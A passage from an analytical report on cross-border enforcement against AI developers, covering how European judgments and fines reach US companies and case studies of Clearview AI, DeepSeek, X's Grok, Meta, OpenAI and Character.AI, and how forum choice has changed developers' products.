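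The company can ask an Irish court to refuse enforcement only on a few grounds, such as that it did not receive the claim in time to defend itself, that the judgment conflicts with another one, or that enforcement would clearly violate basic principles of Irish law. Defamation awards are more open to this last objection than most. Spanish courts ordered the newspaper *Le Monde* to pay Real Madrid €300,000 over an article linking the club to doping. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that French courts must refuse to enforce such an award to the extent that enforcement would clearly infringe press freedom. An award of a few thousand euros for an invented conviction should not face the same objection.

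A Dutch court would have to fix the final amount of the daily penalties ordered in Amsterdam before Offlimits could use Brussels I bis to collect them in Ireland.

Brussels I bis does not cover administrative matters, so a regulator cannot use it to collect a fine in another EU country. If a developer's only European assets are in Dublin, a fine from Ireland's DPC is therefore easier to collect than the same fine from Italy's Garante.

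### In the United States

No treaty obliges American courts to enforce European judgments, so enforcement depends on each state's law. California and Delaware, like most states, have adopted a uniform act under which their courts normally enforce foreign money judgments without retrying the case. They must refuse if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. They may also refuse for other reasons, for example if the claimant had agreed to settle the dispute elsewhere.

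EU law lets the example company's German users sue at home despite a clause naming San Francisco courts, but a Californian judge asked to enforce the German judgment against the parent might refuse because of that clause. The users can avoid this by suing the Dublin subsidiary and collecting in Ireland.

The uniform act excludes fines and other penalties. American courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penal laws, and that rule clearly covers a regulator's fine. A penalty that goes to a private party is harder to classify. In *de Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), a federal appeals court let the owner of rights in photographs of Picasso's works rely on California's act to enforce a €2 million French penalty, because it worked like an award of damages. Offlimits could cite that case, but the comparison is weaker because its own penalties exist to force obedience. The act also covers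 only money, so an American judge may enforce a foreign order to change a product but has no duty to.

Congress set a stricter rule for libel after the American writer Rachel Ehrenfeld lost a case in England to a Saudi businessman. Only 23 copies of her book on the funding of terrorism had reached buyers there. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, an American court may enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or if the defendant would have lost under American law too. The foreign court's power over the defendant must also meet US constitutional standards, and the judgment must be consistent with Section 230 if the defendant is an online service. The claimant has to prove all this, and normally pays the defendant's legal fees if they lose. In 2013 a federal appeals court relied on the Act to refuse to enforce a Nova Scotia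 judgment against a Mississippi blogger.

The Act defines defamation to include similar claims that false speech caused emotional distress. It might therefore still apply if the Dutch resident presented the claim as one about inaccurate personal data.

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 commits its members to enforce one another's civil judgments. It has applied in the EU since September 2023 and in the United Kingdom since July 2025. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it. Ratification would do little for most claims about chatbots, because the convention excludes defamation, privacy, intellectual property and administrative matters. For injuries, it usually covers only physical harm caused by an act in the country whose court gave the judgment. The Milan teenager's claim would probably fall outside that rule, because the illness is psychological and the company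 designed the chatbot in California.

| Decision | Against the Dublin subsidiary | Against the San Francisco parent |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch damages for defamation | Enforceable in Ireland | The SPEECH Act will probably block it |
| Italian damages for the teenager's illness | Enforceable in Ireland | Enforceable if the Milan court's jurisdiction satisfies the Californian judge |
| Dutch ban with daily penalties | Enforceable in Ireland once a Dutch court fixes the sum | Uncertain |
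| Fine from the DPC | Enforceable through the Irish courts | Not enforceable |
| Fine from another EU authority | Mainly against assets in that authority's country | Not enforceable |

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, has collected tens of billions of pictures of faces from the internet. Police and security agencies upload a photograph, and the software returns similar faces with related data. European authorities have repeatedly ruled against the company. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has published summaries of the decisions from EU countries: Italy in *Facial recognition* (2022), Greece in *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022), France in *Facial recognition* (2023), Austria in *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) and the Netherlands in *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The British figure comes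 from *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), published by the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

| Country | Date | Fine | What else the authority ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete the data, appoint an EU representative |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | An enforcement notice |
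| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop processing and delete the data |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete the data |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million | Nothing new; this was the penalty for ignoring the first order |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete the complainant's data, appoint an EU representative |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders with further penalties for disobedience |

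The fines in euros total €95.7 million. The British fine brings the total to roughly €104 million, close to the €107 million given in Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*. The Dutch orders could add as much as €5.1 million, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

Clearview had paid none of this by April 2025. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation with the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia, describes how little the authorities could do. Greece tried to deliver its decision through its consulate in New York, but nobody from Clearview came to collect it. Italy's attempt got no reply, and the state's lawyers advised the Garante to hire an American law firm. Clearview did not attend its hearing in France. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had chosen the maximum fine for its symbolic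 value and did not expect Clearview to pay.

Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU and does nothing there that would bring it under the GDPR. It has not tested that argument in the EU courts. In the Netherlands it did not file an objection to the fine, so it lost the right to appeal.

It did fight in Britain. In 2023 a first-instance tribunal held that the ICO had no power over the company. On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. Its summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) contains three main findings:

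- Monitoring people's behaviour, which brings a foreign company under the GDPR, does not require a human watcher. Automatic collection and sorting of data can be enough if someone might later use the data to profile people.
- It also covers a foreign company whose processing relates to monitoring by somebody else, such as a police force that buys searches.
- The exclusion for activities outside the scope of EU law protects only matters that EU countries have kept under their own control. A private company cannot use it merely because its customers are foreign police.

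The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and whether the fine was justified. Before the lower tribunal could decide, Clearview obtained permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. No ruling had appeared by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) gives the grounds of appeal as described by Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened on the ICO's side. Clearview disputes that it monitors anyone, that its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and that the law covers services to foreign states. According to Privacy International, the whole appeal fails if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people.

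Crane (2026) points out in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* that the appeal concerns the territorial reach of both the EU and UK GDPR. An English judgment would not bind EU courts, though they might find its reasoning useful. A wide reading of "monitoring" could also matter to a developer that trains on Europeans' posts without offering them a service. Clearview is the easier case because its database exists to find individuals, whereas a language model's training data is not normally organized by person.

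Even if the ICO won on jurisdiction, it would not get its money, because an American court would still treat the fine as a foreign penalty. Clearview nevertheless seems to take the British order seriously. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that having to delete the data could end its business. That argument may be partly a litigation tactic, since Clearview has ignored similar orders elsewhere.

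NOYB has tried to put pressure on the people who run Clearview by filing a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) gives the filing date as 28 October 2025. Austrian law makes some deliberate data protection violations a crime, with up to a year in prison. NOYB argues that prosecutors, unlike data protection authorities, can act against managers personally and use EU-wide criminal procedures, which would matter most if those managers travelled to Europe. A complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate. American authorities would be unlikely to extradite anyone for conduct that is not a crime in the United States.

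American courts have changed Clearview's business most. In 2022 the company settled a suit in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data, by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the country. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that a federal appeals court set aside a later settlement of private claims, partly because the deal offered people outside the favoured states "meager" benefits. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* suggests that the company now prefers to argue about jurisdiction because of its defeat in Illinois.

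### DeepSeek

European debt collectors can reach DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, no more easily than they can reach Clearview. But DeepSeek offers its chatbot to the public, so authorities can threaten to cut off its access to users.

In late January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. DeepSeek did not refuse to accept Italian law entirely, since it made promises to the AGCM.

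South Korea's privacy regulator obtained more from DeepSeek. It announced in February 2025 that the company had suspended new downloads of its app, though existing users could keep using it. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and appointed a local agent. The regulator found in April that the company had sent users' data, including what they typed, to firms abroad without consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the app returned on 28 April, about ten weeks after the suspension.

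The outcomes differed partly because DeepSeek cooperated with the Korean regulator from the start, and partly because European law is harder to satisfy. The GDPR allows companies to send personal data to China only with safeguards that work in practice, and a revised privacy policy cannot by itself protect the data from Chinese authorities.

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, relied on those transfer rules in May 2025 when she asked DeepSeek to stop the transfers, make them lawful or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June she notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The two companies had to examine the notice and decide for themselves whether to remove the app. Neither announced a removal in the months that followed.

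*Establish, Then Escape?* reports that about a dozen European authorities were investigating DeepSeek in parallel in mid-2026, and treats any fine as still to come. The Rome judgment suggests that opening an EU office might end those cases, but it would also give the new lead authority assets to seize.

### Acting against the companies a developer depends on

A regulator that cannot reach a developer may still be able to reach the firms that connect it to users. Apple and Google have Irish companies and large European revenues. Under the Digital Services Act, a store that knows an app is illegal and keeps it can lose its protection from liability, so a notice gives the store a reason to remove the app even though it is not an order. Removing an app does not close the developer's website or remove DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and run on a European server without sending data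 to China. That result is reasonable because Kamp's objection concerned the data, not the model.

Courts can also order internet providers to block a service. X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 during a dispute over orders to suspend accounts. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X at the end of that month and took about $3 million towards unpaid fines from the accounts of X and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business. X returned in October after paying its fines and naming a local representative. The seizure was controversial because Starlink was a separate company. Corporate groups therefore face a risk that one part of the business may end up paying another's fines, especially now that SpaceX owns both X and xAI.

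Payment firms can act faster than a court. In May 2025, without an order from any regulator, the card processor for Civitai, an American site for sharing image-generation models, stopped serving it over sexual content, and Civitai banned models that imitate real people.

Organisations that use a developer's product are the easiest to fine because they are usually local. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview. The Dutch authority has told organisations in the Netherlands that using Clearview is illegal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach*. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned the use of AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping. These measures can keep Clearview out of Europe, but they cannot make it delete its images of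 Europeans' faces, because its main customers are in the United States.

To avoid trouble, an app store or card processor under pressure to cut off a developer may drop a lawful service over an allegation that no court has examined. The risk of such a mistake is smaller when an authority has already reached a reasoned decision against the developer, and when the developer can challenge the removal.

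### What an office in Dublin costs and gains

A developer with a subsidiary, staff and revenue in Dublin cannot ignore regulators as Clearview has. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to suspend the processing permanently, and the case ended by September. The DPC could do this because X's Dublin company was subject to the court and would have faced serious consequences for disobeying an order.

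In September 2026 the DPC fined Google €403 million (Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026)). The case followed complaints from European consumer groups, and Google has six months to bring its data processing into compliance (Stanciuc's *Ireland's data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data* (2026)). Google can appeal and delay payment, as others have. But if it loses, an Irish court can enforce the fine against a company that handles billions of euros, whereas Greece has no comparable way to collect from Clearview.

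The example company's Dublin subsidiary also gives claimants somewhere to collect libel and injury awards. The subsidiary receives European subscription payments, so claimants may be able to seize its bank balance even if it owns little else. The parent could let the subsidiary go insolvent, but that would disrupt every European contract.

In return, the company gets a single lead authority for much of its data processing. This helps a company that intends to pay its fines, because without a lead authority several regulators can fine it over the same conduct. Four EU authorities separately fined Clearview for largely the same database. The office also makes it easier to sell to European banks and governments, which want a contracting party they can sue.

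Staying out of Europe therefore makes sense only for a company that needs little from it. Clearview sells mainly to American agencies, so its unpaid fines cost it nothing unless it wants to come back. OpenAI has many European users, so a block would hurt it far more than a fine. DeepSeek is in between, since it can do without Italy but might not want to lose the whole EU.

### American measures against foreign regulators

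The US government has begun to shield American companies from foreign rules. In February 2025 President Trump told the US Trade Representative to consider tariffs in response to digital taxes and fines that the administration regards as unfair. That December the Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU kept enforcing its digital rules against American ones, and named Mistral among the possible targets. A dispute over one developer can thus lead its home government to penalize foreign competitors.

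The United States has also targeted officials and campaigners. In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions for foreigners it holds responsible for censoring Americans. It then revoked the visa of Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge who had blocked X. In December 2025 it barred five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

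The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, warned large technology companies in August 2025 that weakening Americans' privacy or security to satisfy foreign rules could break American law. This makes the Commission a less likely partner for European regulators such as France's, which, according to Solomon, had approached it about Clearview.

Some state legislators want to go further. A 2026 bill in Wyoming, the GRANITE Act, would let people sue foreign governments that try to enforce speech restrictions against them. Anyone planning to enforce a foreign order in a particular state should check whether that state has since passed such a law. These bills would change less than their sponsors suggest, because American courts already refuse to collect foreign fines and a federal statute on the immunity of foreign states would probably defeat most of the lawsuits.

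Neither the threats nor the visa bans have stopped European enforcement. The DPC's fine on Google, the designation of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act and the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic all came in August and September 2026. It is harder to tell whether regulators have settled for smaller fines or quietly dropped cases, because an investigation that never opens leaves no public record.

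## How far forum choice has changed what developers do

Companies often change a product long before anyone enforces an order against them. Regulators and campaigners cite such changes as proof that they chose the right forum. But a change that follows a lawsuit may have other causes, and a promise to one regulator may apply only in its territory.

Leverage, as used here, is a forum's power to change what a company does, whether or not anyone ever collects a fine. Five questions help to measure it:

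- Did the company change its conduct, or only its documents?
- Did the change depend on that forum, or could a case elsewhere have produced it?
- How far beyond the forum's territory did the change reach?
- How long did it last?
- What would the company probably have done anyway?

Nobody can observe the answer to the last question, so the best substitute is to compare how the same company behaved in places with different rules.

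| Pressure | What changed | Did the forum matter? | Reach | Duration | Without the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban on ChatGPT, March 2023 | Privacy notice, training opt-out, declaration of age | Yes, because OpenAI had no lead authority | Notice for everyone, opt-out form for Europe, age button for Italy | The opt-out outlasted the ban | Some of it probably later |
| DPC's talks with Meta, 2024–25 | Training paused, then resumed with more safeguards | Yes, mainly for the length of the pause | EU and EEA | Pause of 11 months | Training from mid-2024 |
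| DPC's court action against X, August 2024 | X stopped training Grok on about three months of posts | Yes | EU and EEA | Permanent | Training would probably have continued |
| DPC's talks on AI agents, late 2026 | Several companies dropped plans to train on private messages | Probably | Apparently Europe | Too early to tell | Unclear |
| Suits against Character.AI, from October 2024 | No open-ended chat for under-18s | American liability law mattered more than the particular court | The whole service | From November 2025 | Probably weaker limits |
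| The Raines' suit against OpenAI, August 2025 | Parental controls | A little | All of ChatGPT | From September 2025 | Probably the same, but later |
| Many governments' reaction to Grok, January 2026 | Limits on sexualised images | No single forum was decisive | Partly global, partly geoblocked | Users still got around the limits in March | Unlikely to have happened so fast |
| EU rules in general, from 2023 | Features delayed, some Llama models withheld | Yes, but companies had other reasons too | EU, sometimes EEA | Usually months, longer for Llama | Some delay |

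### ChatGPT's return to Italy

Italy's ban on ChatGPT led OpenAI to meet the regulator's privacy demands in about four weeks. OpenAI cut off Italian users at the end of March 2023, and the Garante gave it until 30 April to meet most of the conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*).

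OpenAI made some changes only for Italy and others for all of Europe or beyond. According to the Garante's list, quoted in *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy’s demands* (Paganini, 2023), OpenAI published a notice about training for people "in Europe and elsewhere". It gave everyone in Europe, including people who had never used ChatGPT, a form for keeping their data out of training. Only Italians who already had accounts got a button to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. OpenAI also offered to erase false information about people, but told the Garante that correcting it was technically impossible.

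The age measure was the weakest, because a child could press the button or enter a false date of birth. The Garante had also asked OpenAI for a system by the end of September 2023 that could exclude children under 13. OpenAI did not announce software to estimate the age of ChatGPT users generally until September 2025, after the Raines had sued in California.

The opt-out is the most useful change, but the ban may not be its only cause. On 25 April 2023 OpenAI gave all its users, not just Europeans, a switch that kept new chats out of training. *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* described the switch as easier than OpenAI's existing opt-out process. It also announced a subscription for professionals who wanted more control over their data, so business customers were pushing for the same kind of change as the Garante. The ban probably brought the switch forward, and it is the more likely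 cause of the form for non-users, who had no commercial influence over OpenAI.

The Cross-Border Data Forum goes further, saying that European investigations helped make OpenAI set up in Europe and that the company would not have done so voluntarily. The dates do not support so strong a claim, because OpenAI formed its Irish company six days before the ban. A company with millions of European customers would also normally open a European office at some point.

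The Garante could act this quickly because OpenAI had no lead authority at the time. An authority that tried the same against OpenAI today would need to use the GDPR's urgent procedure. OpenAI's changes stayed in place after the Garante's later fine was annulled, because OpenAI had made them to get the ban lifted.

### Training on Europeans' posts

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train its models on public posts by European adults. The DPC raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. Training began on 27 May 2025. The DPC attributes the pause to the problems it had identified, while Meta blamed "regulatory unpredictability", according to Euronews (2025). NOYB had also complained in 11 countries in June 2024, so the DPC was not the only source of pressure.

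The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta changed in the meantime. Meta notified users in both 2024 and 2025, gave them more time to react, and made its objection form easier to use and available inside the apps. It also removed identifying details from the data, filtered the data sets and the model's outputs, and rewrote its risk assessments.

The safeguards around Meta's training plan improved, but Meta still trained on the public posts of every adult who did not object, and still relied on its legitimate interest instead of asking for consent. The Cross-Border Data Forum therefore overstates the change when it concludes that Meta's final conditions "bore little resemblance to its original proposal".

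Meta paused the same plan in the United Kingdom in June 2024 after a request from the ICO, and announced in September that it would go ahead with a simpler objection form. The British pause lasted about three months and the European one 11. The company and the plan were the same, so the difference probably came from the forum, and in particular from the DPC's decision to ask all the European authorities for a common opinion. It is less clear whether Europeans gained much from the extra eight months, since people in both places ended up with a right to object.

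In September 2024 a Meta executive told an Australian Senate inquiry that the company did not offer Australians the opt-out it offered Europeans, because Europe's legal framework was different. Meta could easily have extended the opt-out form to Australians but chose not to.

X, by contrast, started training before it had dealt with the DPC's concerns. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court, the first time it had used its urgent power to do so as a lead authority. The judge noted that X had introduced protective measures months after the processing began and had not given them to all users at once (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

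X's promise is often described too broadly. Pinsent Masons (2025) writes that X agreed never to train Grok on EU users' data and deleted what it had already used. *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (Data Protection Commission, 2024) describes a narrower promise, covering public posts that X processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (Irish Times, 2024) describes a wider promise that covered any of X's AI systems but was temporary. X later made its promise permanent.

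The narrow reading better fits what happened next. On 11 April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, including whether this use was lawful and whether X had been open about it. If X had stopped such training altogether, the inquiry could concern only past training.

Although X's promise was narrow, it is the clearest case in Europe of legal pressure changing what a developer did. X had already begun the processing and stopped only once it was in court. The result also depended on X having a company in Dublin.

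### Promises made before a launch

Most of the DPC's influence is less visible than litigation. Between 2021 and 2025 it discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepSeek (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Most of these discussions ended with recommendations. Transparency was an issue in 72% of the supervision team's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*).

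These figures measure the DPC's activity, not how many of the 180 products companies substantially changed, delayed or abandoned. A recommendation to rewrite a notice counts the same as one to stop using children's data. LinkedIn is one of the few examples with public details. In March 2025 it told the DPC that it would train its own models on European members' data from November. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn made changes, including clearer notices, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*. LinkedIn still went ahead, though later than for other members, whose data it had been using since 2024.

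A more significant change came on 4 December 2026. Some companies let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, connect to the user's email and messages. Several had planned to train their models on these private communications. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) told them that this would break the GDPR, and they promised not to do it, according to the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). The promise also protects people who wrote to someone with an agent and would have had no idea that a developer could use their messages.

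This case does better on the first question than Meta's, since the companies dropped a use of data instead of adding safeguards to it. The answers to the other questions are weaker. The DPC did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether they keep their word. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* describes the promise as covering Europe, so American users may get nothing from it. Some companies might also have backed down without the DPC once their customers found out. Talks continue about health data and other sensitive information, on which only some companies have made commitments.

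The UK regulator, the ICO, has obtained similar promises without being any developer's lead authority under the GDPR. In January 2026 it said its work had led to changes in AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta (ICO, *We're influencing change to AI products and services*, 2026). By October, ten developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data (Stan, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, 2026). The ICO had also been in talks with an eleventh developer, xAI, but paused them when it opened a formal investigation into Grok.

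DeepSeek's presence on the list is surprising because the company had told the Garante that European law did not apply to it. A company may accept a regulator's recommendations because following them takes little effort. The ICO acknowledges that the way developers train models still makes it hard for them to comply with British data protection law, and has raised the problem with the government.

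### Suits over teenagers in the United States

American lawsuits changed products for teenagers before any jury reached a verdict. Character.AI announced new safety measures when Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, and introduced a separate model for teenagers that December, after families in Texas also sued. In October 2025 it said it would end open-ended conversations for everyone under 18 by 25 November.

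The last step was the most drastic and the hardest to attribute to a single cause. In the preceding months a judge had refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case, more families had sued, and the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from seven chatbot companies. California had passed a law on companion chatbots, and US senators had proposed banning them for minors. Minors were also a small share of the company's users, so it lost relatively little business.

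The choice of court probably mattered less than the choice of country. Garcia sued in federal court in Florida, and the families in other states might have obtained the same change. All of them had access to American civil procedure, with juries, extensive disclosure of documents and lawyers who work for a share of the award. The change also protected teenagers in Europe, although no European court had ordered anything.

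OpenAI reacted faster. It promised parental controls on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, and launched them on 29 September. It was presumably already working on them, since five weeks is a short time to design such a feature. The controls are limited because a teenager has to agree to link accounts and can later unlink them, although the parent is told.

Some of the pressure did depend on where OpenAI is incorporated and headquartered. On 5 September 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California wrote to the company about the deaths of young users. They were deciding whether to oppose its restructuring, which gave them leverage that officials in other states lacked. OpenAI had already promised the controls, so the letter can explain the company's urgency but not its decision to introduce them.

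### Grok's image limits

X first restricted Grok's image editing to paying subscribers in early January 2026. On 14 January it announced two further limits together, so the restrictions did not start locally and then become worldwide. One stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. The other geoblocked the generation of such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as DW quotes the statement.

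News organisations disagreed about where the first limit applied. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes it as worldwide, while the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) describes it as applying only where editing is illegal. X had written that the restriction applied to "all users", including paying ones, which does not settle which countries it covered. The geoblock applied only to Grok inside X.

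A day after the limit was announced, The Washington Times (2026) found that people without a subscription could still edit images. Two months later, the video that Offlimits made before its March hearing showed that the safeguards could still fail.

The January changes cannot be attributed to any single forum. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation, and California announced its own investigation on the day of X's statement. The Amsterdam order then added a penalty and a duty that geoblocking could not satisfy. Ireland's inquiry into the images cannot explain the January limits because it opened in February, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC launches probe into X’s Grok images* (2026).

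Later events suggest that xAI has not accepted a general ban. In July 2026 it sued to strike down Minnesota's ban on tools for undressing people in images, the first in the United States, arguing that the constitutional right to free speech protects such tools (Stan (2026), *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban*). A company can object to a badly drafted law without wanting to do what it forbids, but the suit makes xAI's voluntary limits harder to rely on. Also in July, a British MP, Jess Asato, asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc (2026), *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

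### Features and models kept out of Europe

Companies can also respond to a strict forum by delaying or withholding a product there. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, four months after its American and British launch, because the DPC had wanted more information first. Google used the delay to add notices and user controls. Meta's assistant arrived in the EU in March 2025, a year and a half after its American launch, and in 2024 Meta withheld some models from the EU, as RTÉ reports. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025, blaming the EU's Digital Markets Act.

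Part of this delay would have happened under any law. Anthropic offered Claude in the United States and Britain in July 2023, in the EU in May 2024 and in Canada that June. Canadians waited longer than Europeans, though Canada had nothing like the AI Act. Translation, computing capacity and the number of likely customers also affect the order of launches. Regulation is a better explanation when a company launches almost everywhere except Europe, as Google did with Bard in May 2023.

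Meta's Llama licences are a rare case of a developer itself using domicile as the test. The licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images, released in 2024, gives no rights to people domiciled in the EU or to companies with a principal place of business there. The licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, has the same exclusion, and all Llama 4 models process images. The exclusion does not apply to people who only use products built on these models.

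The example company could therefore build a product on Llama 4 in San Francisco and sell it to Germans, while a competitor in Berlin could not use the model. The example company's own Dublin subsidiary could not take the licence either. Meta attributed its decision in 2024 to Europe's unpredictable regulation. Excluding European companies from the licence may help Meta argue that it has not placed the model on the EU market, but it does not protect the privacy or safety of the Germans who use the product.

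### Whether Europe's rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the best-known account of how one region's rules can govern the rest of the world. Her 2012 article and 2020 book call this the Brussels effect. The effect is *de facto* when companies adopt EU rules everywhere because that is cheaper than running several versions of a product, and *de jure* when other governments copy the rules into their own law.

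Bradford's theory sets five conditions for the *de facto* effect. The market must be too big to abandon, its regulators must be able to enforce their rules, and the rules must be stricter than elsewhere. The rules must also govern something that cannot move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, the product must be indivisible, meaning that making a separate version for Europe is impractical or too expensive.

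In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They expected parts of the EU's planned AI law to produce both forms of the effect, and thought the *de facto* form especially likely for large American technology companies selling systems the law would class as high-risk. Their forecast cannot be tested yet because the EU has since postponed its rules for those systems.

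For privacy, the fifth condition has mostly failed because developers can treat users differently by location. Meta filtered its training data by the user's country and showed an objection form only to Europeans, and X geoblocked image generation. The best counterexample is the switch OpenAI gave all its users, although commercial demand may explain it as well as Italian pressure does.

The condition is more likely to hold for what a finished model will and will not do, because developers prefer to train one model for everyone. Even then, they can often filter the model's answers differently in each country. A court can word an order so that a product is harder to divide by country, as the Amsterdam judge did with Grok.

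There is some evidence for the *de jure* form. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on systems used in sensitive areas, much as the EU's does. But the United States has threatened the EU over its digital rules instead of copying them, and the EU has been loosening its own rules, so governments now have less reason to treat the AI Act as a finished model.

### Arbitrage and fragmentation

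*AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage & Regulatory Capture*, by Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold, argues that countries use AI, privacy and copyright rules to advance their own interests, while companies try to steer the outcome. Governments then face a trade-off, because if their rules differ, companies can exploit the gaps (regulatory arbitrage) or may face a costly patchwork. Groups of like-minded countries may harmonise their rules to avoid this, but Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect competing interests to get in the way.

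Some companies have used legal gaps, but it is harder to show that any developer moved in order to do so. Stability AI avoided an English ruling on its training because the evidence placed the training abroad, and xAI chose Texas courts for disputes with its users. However, electricity, land and chips explain the location of most large data centres at least as well as copyright law does. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in California despite its new AI law, though they would gain little by leaving because the law would probably still cover them.

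Competition between governments is better documented. The EU postponed its high-risk rules and is considering changes that would make training on personal data easier, after years of complaints that its laws hold back European companies. The possibility that investment will go elsewhere can be enough to change the rules, so companies may not need to relocate.

Companies also complain that fragmented rules burden them without protecting anyone. In September 2024 Meta and dozens of other companies and researchers published an open letter calling European decisions on AI training fragmented and unpredictable. The complaint is partly justified. About a dozen authorities investigated OpenAI or DeepSeek in parallel, and a court overturned the only fine either company received for generative AI. Llama's licence also burdens European companies without a matching benefit to users.

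Economists have found large losses from strict privacy rules, but these findings do not isolate the effect of fragmentation. Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of apps from Google's store and halved the arrival of new ones. These are the effects of a single law applied across the EU, and a perfectly uniform GDPR could have had the same effects.

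The cases above also show that having several forums can bring faster protection. Italy acted on ChatGPT within four months of its launch because it did not have to wait for another authority, and a Dutch foundation obtained an order against Grok when the lead authority's inquiry had barely begun. A single regulator would have spared the companies some duplication, but people would then have depended entirely on that regulator to act quickly. Duplication is easier to justify when the authorities share evidence and one of them can produce a result for everyone, as the EDPB's opinion on AI models partly did, than when several authorities investigate the same launch for years without any of them reaching a decision.

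### Effects on frontier safety practice

Almost all of these changes concern personal data, content or children. There is much less evidence that forum choice has changed how developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, secure them or decide whether to release them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, asks developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Many developers had committed to safety frameworks before the code existed. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own. Meta published one in February 2025, months before it rejected the code. So the frameworks came mostly from voluntary commitments. The AI Act and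 California's SB 53 make such commitments harder to abandon quietly, and that may be the two laws' main effect.

The conditions that Delaware and California set for OpenAI's restructuring fit the same pattern. They depended on the forum more than any other safety measure did, but OpenAI had already, in September 2024, given its safety committee authority to delay releases. The attorneys general made that authority, which the company could have withdrawn, a condition of the restructuring.

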